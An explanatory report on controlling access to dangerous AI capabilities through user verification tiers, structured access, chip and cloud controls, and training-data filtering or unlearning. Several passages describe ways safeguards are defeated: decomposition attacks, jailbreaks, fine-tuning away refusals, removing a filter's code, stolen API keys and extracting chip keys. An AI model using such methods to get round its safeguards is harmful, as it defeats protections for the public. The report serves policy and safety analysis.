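# Access controls on AI against malicious misuse: certified users, reduced models and points of control

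## What are access controls on AI, and what are they for?

Developers and governments use access controls on artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who can use which abilities of an AI system, and on what conditions. The controls are meant to prevent people from using AI to cause harm, while keeping the burden on everyone else tolerable. Most of the current effort goes into cybersecurity and biology, where the strongest models can help attackers and professionals want much the same help for their ordinary work.

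A harmful request to an AI model can be worded exactly like a legitimate one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over a customer database. A list of these flaws would help the program's maintainer repair them, but it would also help a criminal who had obtained the code break in. The text of the request doesn't show which of them is asking, because anyone can claim the code is theirs. OpenAI conceded in the same document that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "created friction for good-faith work".

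Biology has the same problem. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a model should explain which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs this information, but so does someone trying to make a virus that evades the immune system. A developer that judges requests by wording alone will block some legitimate ones (over-refusal) and answer some harmful ones (under-refusal). Attackers can deliberately cause under-refusals through a decomposition attack, in which they take a request the model would refuse, such as how to alter a virus so that it avoids immune detection, and split it into questions that each look like coursework.

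Misuse here means deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) counts any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society as malicious, which excludes accidents. A dual-use capability is a model's ability to do something that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The 2018 paper already included software that looks for vulnerabilities as an example.

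How far a person can exploit such a capability depends on which parts of the system they can reach. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. With a hosted interface, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send and receive text through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other people's software. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which can add a skill or weaken the model's refusals. Weights, hosted interfaces and fine-tuning access are all AI components, a term that also covers the chips, data and algorithms that go into a model and the tools that users connect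 to it. A point of control is any place where some party can grant or refuse access to one of these components.

### Users, models and requests

Public discussion often runs together three measures that treat the vulnerability request quite differently.

A developer can restrict who may use the model by checking a person's identity, and perhaps their employer or qualifications, before giving them access to the capability. The maintainer can get the repair list once certified, but the criminal has to forge or steal a credential. This is the only one of the measures that uses information from outside the conversation. It also gives the developer a record linking real names to sensitive questions, which Wybitul acknowledges is a surveillance risk.

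The developer can instead reduce what the model is able to do, by leaving material out of its training data or by training it afterwards to lose knowledge it has (unlearning). The criminal then gets no useful answer, but neither does the maintainer. If the knowledge is really gone, clever wording should not help the criminal get it, but Wybitul cites findings that many unlearning methods mask knowledge instead of removing it.

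Developers can leave a capability in the model and try to block individual requests to use it. They do this by training the model to refuse, or by running a blocking classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers for restricted content. Both methods can respond to context, but the user supplies that context. A criminal who claims to have a contract to test a company's defences gives the classifier the same information as an honest tester would.

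In practice developers combine the measures, which is one reason people confuse them. Wybitul's proposal joins a classifier to a check on the user. The system would refuse ambiguous requests by default, sort the model's output into categories of risk, and release each category to people with the matching credential. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An attacker would then need a credential rather than just a well-chosen phrase. Wybitul offers this as a high-level design and has not tested it. It also depends on the classifier, because a credential check protects nothing if the classifier fails to flag a question as restricted.

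### The licensing proposal of 2018

The idea of controlling access to AI in this way took shape when researchers routinely published their methods and often their code, and others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and 25 co-authors, drawing on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, asked whether that openness should have exceptions. One model they proposed studying was "central access licensing".

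Such a licence would let customers use a capability at a central location, for instance a group of secure, linked data centres, without ever receiving the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges the mood of a text) this way for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues saw that the arrangement could also improve security. A provider could limit the speed of use, which would hinder attacks that depend on volume. It could ban malicious use in its terms, which would give it a clear basis for legal action. It could also charge enough to make mass spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim) unprofitable, much as earlier reformers had hoped to deter spam by requiring a small amount of computation for every email.

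They acknowledged that central access has weaknesses. It keeps the technology from well-intentioned researchers as well as from criminals. A customer may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Central access also concentrates AI in a few organisations, whose own staff might abuse it. Some people at the workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

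The proposal ended with four questions: how well a provider can tell whether a use is malicious, how a user can tell whether the provider is malicious, which services should be available only per use, and whether the technological gap is wide enough to prevent people without access from building the same thing themselves. The last question matters most for the whole approach, because a licence controls very little if anyone can make what it covers.

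A related suggestion in the same work is closer to what developers now do. Particularly hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, might be available only to organisations that met set criteria, for example by having established security routines or consenting to random inspection. This suggestion outlined the idea of certified users eight years before the large cybersecurity programmes of 2026.

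### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI ran the first prominent experiment a year later, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses. The company published a much smaller model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It did not claim that this barrier would last long. It wrote that some researchers could reproduce the work, and that it aimed to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

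OpenAI then carried out a staged release, publishing a family of models one after another with time in between to look for harm. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion after nine months. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions, either through a secure interface or under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use.

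OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 drew immediate criticism. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Others soon reproduced the model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

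When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is weak support for staged release. The company had watched public forums, where it found some talk of spam and phishing but no sign of anyone writing the code, and Solaiman and colleagues say that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. GPT-2 may also have been of little use to criminals. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, the full model scored 6.91 and the version that anybody could already download scored 6.72, so by the end the restriction held back very little. However, partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI had no way to stop that once the weights were public.

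When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and gave approved customers access through a hosted interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open model that turns out to have harmful applications. Developers could experiment, but each proposed product had to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked who the end users would be, how the applicant would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. Open-endedness mattered because a tool that generates unlimited text from any prompt is the easiest to abuse. OpenAI cut off access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigning).

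The strict limits on access lasted about seventeen months. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing better safeguards, but kept its application reviews, monitoring and a free content filter. In effect, it relaxed control over who could use the model and relied more on controlling how they used it.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), the fullest theoretical account of the subject, centres on the contrast between the two releases. It argues that a model is both information and a tool. It is information because people can copy, inspect and share its weights, and a tool because it does things for them when run on a computer. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it.

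Shevlane argues that withholding some of the information about a model cannot separate good uses from bad, because no amount of "how to" knowledge permits only the good ones. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could either get nothing out of it or find a substitute for the code online and get everything. Published information also cannot be recalled, and its first recipients can pass it on. Shevlane calls this approach selective disclosure and puts GPT-2 in the same category. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not just at deception, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. GPT-3 counts as an early example of structured access.

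The scheme has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how much. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. Use controls are fragile without the second kind. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse every dangerous request, a user can train the refusals away once the weights are published or leaked. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

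Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedures around it. A developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could strip medical text from the training data, which is a software control. It could instead use a procedural control, leaving the model unchanged but vetting customers and turning away those who want to diagnose patients. The procedural control keeps the model's medical knowledge available to other customers, and the developer can change it quickly. It works far better on a hosted service, where the developer can see what customers are doing, set quotas and close accounts. Shevlane considers structured access "an uphill struggle" when the model runs on a user's own computer, though technical locks exist, such as weights that perform well only with a secret key.

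Access controls are appealing in large part because they let a developer change its mind. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. A hosted model is a partial exception, because its developer can withdraw it or narrow its scope after harm appears.

The obvious objection, raised at the Oxford workshop, is that structured access gives a few companies power over everyone else. Shevlane has two answers. First, open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over how others use it, so it does not share out the power to set rules. Second, free availability does not necessarily help the weak most, since the police would still make the arrests if handcuffs went on general sale. Both points are fair, but they show only that openness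 is a poor remedy for concentrated power, not that structured access is harmless. To guard against harm, Shevlane relies on governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access, but OpenAI decided for itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit.

### Present practice

The leading developers now sell access in tiers, which determine what each user can do and on what conditions. OpenAI began a cybersecurity pilot in February 2026 and by April had added tiers in which stronger verification unlocks more powerful capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for vetted security professionals, while the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one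 underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

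## At which points between chips and users can access be controlled?

The access tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic sell operate at a single point of control, the interface between the developer's servers and its customers. A person who wants to do harm with AI also depends on a company that makes chips, perhaps another that rents them out, and a developer that gathers data and trains a model. They often also need something unrelated to AI, such as a chemical or a few hundred social media accounts. Someone at each of these points may be able to refuse access.

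*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides a harmful act into stages called the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities for the act, the act causes harm by some route, and other people respond by punishing the perpetrator or changing the rules. In 2019, for example, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. The student needed both a language model and an open comment form. The US government's comment portal later added tests to block automated programs, which restricted access to the form but not to the model.

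Access controls act when people acquire capabilities, but they can also help later. Police can use a hosted model's logs to find out who produced a design, and a hidden mark in a generated image can help a social media platform recognise it. Anderljung and Hazell expect later interventions to separate misuse from legitimate use more accurately, because by then others can see what the person made and how they used it. They favour restricting capabilities where later interventions are too weak, as with nuclear weapons, or where the possible harm is very large.

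The information available to enforce an access control depends on where it is applied. A chip exporter knows who bought the chip but not what model it will run, while the operator of a hosted model can read users' requests.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What they can refuse | What they can see of the user | Can they withdraw access? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers and exporters, under government rules | A sale or shipment | The buyer and the declared destination | Not after delivery, unless the chip needs a renewable licence | Smuggled chips; models that run on ordinary computers |
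| Cloud computing | Cloud providers | Rental of chips | Billing details, number of chips, hours of use | Yes, at any time | Small models; projects split between accounts; people with their own chips |
| Training data | Developers and dataset owners | A copy of the dataset, or its use in a model | At most, the account that downloaded it | No, once someone has copied it | Data that is already public |
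| Published methods | Researchers, journals, patent offices | Publication | Nothing | No | Independent rediscovery |
| Model weights | The developer, then hosting platforms | A download | Account details at the time of download | Only from people who have no copy yet | Every existing copy |
| Developer's interface | The developer | A user, a request, a volume of use | Account, requests and answers | Yes, at any time | Stolen credentials; harmful tasks split into innocent questions |
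| Fine-tuning access | The developer, if it keeps the weights | A training job or particular examples | Account and training examples | Yes, while the tuned model stays on its servers | Innocent-looking examples that weaken refusals |
| Resellers and applications | The reseller or application maker | An end customer | The end customer, whom the original supplier may not see | Yes, though the supplier may have to cut off everyone | Operators that do not check |
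| Non-AI inputs | Chemical and DNA suppliers, social media platforms | An order or an account | The buyer's identity and the order | Yes for accounts, rarely for delivered goods | Acts that need no special materials; unlisted substances |

### Chips

Chips are a promising point of control because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would affect little else. Governments already restrict exports of these chips, but once a chip has been exported, nobody can recall it or control what its owner does with it (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute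 Providers*).

A location check would at least expose smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a private key, a secret number unique to it. The delay indicates roughly how far the chip is from each server, and several such estimates narrow down its position. An owner gains little by slowing the replies, since a regulator can treat an uncertain location as a forbidden one. However, an owner who extracted the private key could load it onto another chip in a permitted country and use that chip to send the replies.

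Some chips are already tracked. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. In November 2026 the company announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. O'Gara and colleagues write that one developer may use about that many to train a leading model, so coverage is still small.

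The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A co-sponsor recalled that NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do the tracking.

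Tracking can reveal that a chip has gone astray, but the chip keeps working. A chip licence based on expiring cryptographic keys is meant to solve that problem. It would work as follows:

1. A licence provider, such as a regulator, writes a short digital file that names one chip and a permitted amount of work. It signs the file with a private key that only it holds.
2. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, and uses it to check that the signature is genuine.
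3. A meter on the chip counts the work. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. A chip that runs at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use these up in about a week.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity until its operator loads a new licence.

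Each licence also carries a higher number than the last, so an operator cannot reuse an old one. The chip can do all of this without an internet connection, which is why researchers call the scheme offline licensing. A regulator could disable a smuggled chip by ceasing to issue licences for it, without having to find the chip or send it a signal.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. For AI chips, the best case under the 2024 design was that a firmware update (a change to a device's built-in software) could bring licensing to both new and previously sold chips within 12 months. That timeline was optimistic, since *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, still describes on-chip enforcement as largely a matter of policy proposals, a view it takes from recent feasibility surveys.

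Controlling AI through hardware is politically hard, but the technical obstacles also seem greater than two papers suggest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives adoption, not technical feasibility, as the main limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the chief objection to remote disablement as political, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could switch off. But chip security has mostly protected owners from outsiders, and here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and possibly a government's resources. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with the meter and bypassing the slowdown among the attacks that designers still have to defeat.

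### Cloud computing

A cloud provider keeps its chips and rents out time on them, so it can end a customer's access in the middle of a project. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a banking practice in which a business verifies a customer's identity before serving them.

Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, initially around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the hour and know how fast their chips are, so they could estimate each customer's total without looking at code or data. For scale, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a customer would need about 39,000 chips running at full speed for 30 days to reach that total.

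Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would ask for proof of incorporation and the identities of the directors and beneficial owners, the people who really control the company. It would check these against official registries and sanctions lists and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would keep watching for changes, such as use that looked like training when the customer had described something else. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government, which could forbid the provider to serve them.

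US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers evaded this rule by splitting their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could similarly split a project between accounts or providers, and antitrust law might limit how much information rival providers can share to detect this. Requiring checks also does not guarantee that providers will carry them out. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Providers also have difficulty verifying a customer's stated purpose, particularly if they sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

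For deliberate misuse, the larger gap is that the scheme does not cover the computing power people use to run finished models. Egan and Heim designed it to monitor the training of the most advanced models. A criminal who rents eight chips to run a downloaded model would perform about one five-thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month, far below the threshold.

Cloud providers already collect identifying information from their customers for billing, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which also notes that the US Department of Commerce proposed mandatory identity checks on foreign customers in early 2024. A more ambitious rule, under which providers must refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, was still a proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote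 Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect in November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. This gives some data centre operators a reason to find out who owns their customers. But because the rule sorts customers by where their company is based, it does little to stop criminals in other countries.

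### Data, methods and weights

Chips and cloud services are scarce, but the next components in the chain are information, which can be copied. A developer can leave dangerous material out of its training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. The owner of a dataset can also restrict who gets it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) analyses access to each component of an AI system separately, and for data it distinguishes direct access from interfaces that only allow certain functions or return statistics. Such an interface lets the owner keep control of the dataset, which is lost once others can download it. A dataset's size does little to prevent downloads. The Pile, a text collection used to train many language models, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

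Access to research methods can only be controlled before they are published, when no one knows who will read them. Researchers can withhold a discovery, conferences can require an ethics review, and in extreme cases a government can impose secrecy on a patent. Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on such knowledge blunt but occasionally justified.

Model weights are harder to use than a paper because running them requires hardware. Solaiman and colleagues mainly argue that making a component available does not make it usable, and they estimate what it takes to run particular models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download), requires at least eight high-end NVIDIA chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. That cost deters many people, but it isn't an access control, because nobody decides who can pay and users can rent the chips instead.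 Smaller models trained on the outputs of a strong one can run on a personal computer.

Platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can control access by requiring an account before download or by taking a model down. Removing a model stops new users from getting it there but doesn't affect existing copies. Built-in safeguards don't solve this, because users can remove them. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

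### Interfaces, fine-tuning and resellers

Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a developer can combine checks on users with checks on requests by monitoring behaviour over time on its own interface. Someone who repeatedly produces suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the model than someone who triggers a filter once, and filters sometimes flag harmless requests. DALL-E 2, for example, flagged a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

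The developer learns more about what a user is trying to do than anyone else who can control access. This also makes its monitoring intrusive, especially for companies that send it confidential material. But what it learns is tied to an account. Solaiman and colleagues warn of stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. A criminal using one can appear in the records as a legitimate business.

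Fine-tuning needs a separate control. Solaiman and colleagues cite evidence that it can override a model's safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights private and the customer means no harm. A developer that vets users of its strongest model but lets anyone fine-tune it may undo its own restrictions. The developer can inspect the training examples that customers have to upload, but if harmless examples can weaken refusals, it would also have to test the tuned model.

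Resellers and applications put another company between the supplier and the user. The developer of a hosted model may see only the application's account, with thousands of people behind it. The developer can ask the application maker to check them, as OpenAI did when it reviewed proposed GPT-3 products, but if the checks fail, the developer may have to cut off honest users as well. Cloud providers have the same problem with sublessors, customers who rent the chips on to others, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers should look into them. With open-weight models, a third party can offer a hosted service, and the developer has no account to close. Such services can also bring a capability to people who could not run the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of applications built on image generators that people, including minors, have used to create intimate images of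 others without consent.

### Materials and accounts

Some harmful acts need an ingredient that no model can supply. The export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and the substances used to make them, not information about them. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can compare requested sequences with those of known pathogens before shipping, and many already do.

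A propaganda campaign needs accounts that look authentic. Anderljung and Hazell note that a social media platform could require identity documents or charge a small fee for each account. The fee would cost an ordinary user little but add up for somebody who wants thousands of accounts.

Unlike controls earlier in the chain, these controls work no matter which model the person used, including one downloaded years before. However, many acts need no such ingredient. To break into a computer system, an attacker may need only a model, a computer and an internet connection. Cybersecurity therefore depends more on controlling the model itself than chemistry or biology does.

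### A toxicity model from data to purchase

MegaSyn is a model that proposes new molecules for drug discovery, and it normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. In a 2021 experiment, two researchers reversed this so that it selected for predicted toxicity. Anderljung and Hazell report that a 2015 MacBook produced a list of more than 40,000 predicted toxins within a few hours.

Controls on computing power would not have prevented this experiment, because a laptop requires neither an export licence for advanced chips nor a cloud account. Egan and Heim say their KYC scheme would miss this line of research. Restricting the training data would have come too late, because the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software. It would also have made the model less useful for drug discovery, since such a model has to recognise toxicity to avoid it. Withholding the method might delay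 imitators, but only those who could not work out the idea themselves.

The form of release matters more. If the developer publishes the weights, any user can reverse the preference as the researchers did. If the developer offers the model only through an interface, it can block molecules above a set level of predicted toxicity and create an approval process for scientists who need them, for example to develop treatments. It can also log each user's requests. For these controls to work, the developer would have to refuse fine-tuning jobs that restore the blocked behaviour, and any company that built a drug-design application on the model would have to apply the same limits and keep records of its own customers. Anderljung and Hazell accept that a determined and skilled person could still train a separate model, but argue that reducing the number of people with the capability is worthwhile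 anyway.

Even then, the person has only a list of predictions. To make one of the substances, they would have to obtain the ingredients or pay a chemical synthesis company. The supplier could check the customer, screen the order and alert the police. Anderljung and Hazell think measures of this kind probably matter more here than restrictions on the model. But a screening list covers only substances already recognised as dangerous. To catch a new one, the supplier would need a model much like MegaSyn to predict its toxicity.

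## How can a capability be removed from a model before release?

Export rules, customer checks and interface limits restrict who can reach a dangerous capability but leave it in the model. A developer can instead release a reduced model that lacks the capability. This is most attractive for open-weight models, since nobody can vet the users of a downloaded copy, but it also helps with hosted models, because someone who steals an account still can't get the capability. Developers can make a reduced model by data filtering, by unlearning, or by a newer method that confines the knowledge to a part of the network that engineers can later switch off.

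### Refusing and not knowing

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further (fine-tuning it) on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds to a question about, say, altering a virus, but most of its information about viruses stays in the weights. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), explain that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden ones back.

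If a model never acquired the knowledge needed for misuse, an attacker has to supply it. Researchers test whether a model still holds such knowledge by briefly fine-tuning it on the forbidden subject. If it does, a few examples are enough to recover the knowledge. Otherwise, the model learns only what the examples contain.

### Filtering the training data

The training data for a large model includes hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read or for a strong AI model to grade at a reasonable price. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models), designed a two-stage filter to solve this problem. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of those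 terms. Almost 92% did not, and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then screened the rest and let through those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main phase of training they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the text search had caught, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, which used more scientific and instructional text, they compared the text search alone, which removed 9.36% of documents, with the full two-stage filter, which removed 4.96%.

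O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall noticeably.

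The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. The best safeguards that developers can add after training failed more than ten times sooner, and some failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on that text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

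Ten thousand training steps is still not many, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

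A filtered model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when shown each abstract with its question. An attacker with the right papers, or a model connected to a search engine, could make up for some of the missing training this way. The attacker could also read the papers directly, so the model may not add much. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

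A model that lacks dual-use knowledge can still use it when it is supplied, and on a hosted service this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. A certified vaccine designer would then get informed answers, while everyone else would use the same weights without access to the database.

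Anthropic's own experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data gave a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding this information, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a strong model, to judge each document. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful), but it cost too much to run on the whole dataset. The researchers instead used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement as a second check, the filter stopped working,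 and the trained model did slightly better on weapons questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25% and the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above that level. Scores on code, prose, mathematics and ordinary science did not drop significantly at the threshold they chose, although stricter thresholds reduced the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. The study shows that filtering can be selective, but the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

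Filtering doesn't suit every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

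### Genome models without dangerous viruses

Some biological models learn from DNA sequences instead of prose. This makes training data much easier to select, since databases label each genome with the organism it came from. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 to predict and generate DNA. The institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, and the model handles those viruses poorly as a result. It kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which are useful in medicine and biotechnology.

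Public databases offer the genomes of many human viruses for free, so the expense that might deter someone from retraining a text model hardly applies here. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 such viruses, which made it better at predicting the sequences of others it had not seen. It was still only slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape immunity. Leaving out the data therefore made the model harder to misuse, but by less than the text experiments might suggest.

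### Holding back cyber skills

Anthropic has tried to limit cyber skills in its generally available Opus models, while reserving its Mythos models for vetted users. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, ITPro reported. It avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July. Avoiding such training is milder than filtering, because the developer doesn't teach the skill but leaves in the material from which a model could learn it.

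Opus 5 improved substantially at cyber tasks anyway, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. In one of the company's tests, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). But it produced a working exploit, a program that uses a vulnerability to attack, in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. This difference is useful in a publicly available model because a maintainer fixing code needs to find the flaw but often doesn't need a working exploit.

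The difference between the two lines soon disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the restricted model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests. Three weeks later Anthropic made Opus 5.5 generally available, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 differently, so this doesn't prove that holding back cyber training has no effect. Anthropic depended on blocking classifiers to limit what the public could do with Opus 5.5.

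AISI thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomous work, The Decoder reported when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early Mythos model in the institute's tests. If that is right, filtering training data is a poor way to remove cyber skills. A developer can leave out papers on a few dozen pathogens, but a model has to understand code to find a flaw in it, and few customers would pay for a programming assistant that doesn't understand code.

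### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers a problem afterwards would have to train the model again. Unlearning starts from the finished model and takes much less computation. The developer collects a "forget" set of documents on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set covering what the model should still handle. It then trains the model to do badly on the first set while keeping its performance on the second.

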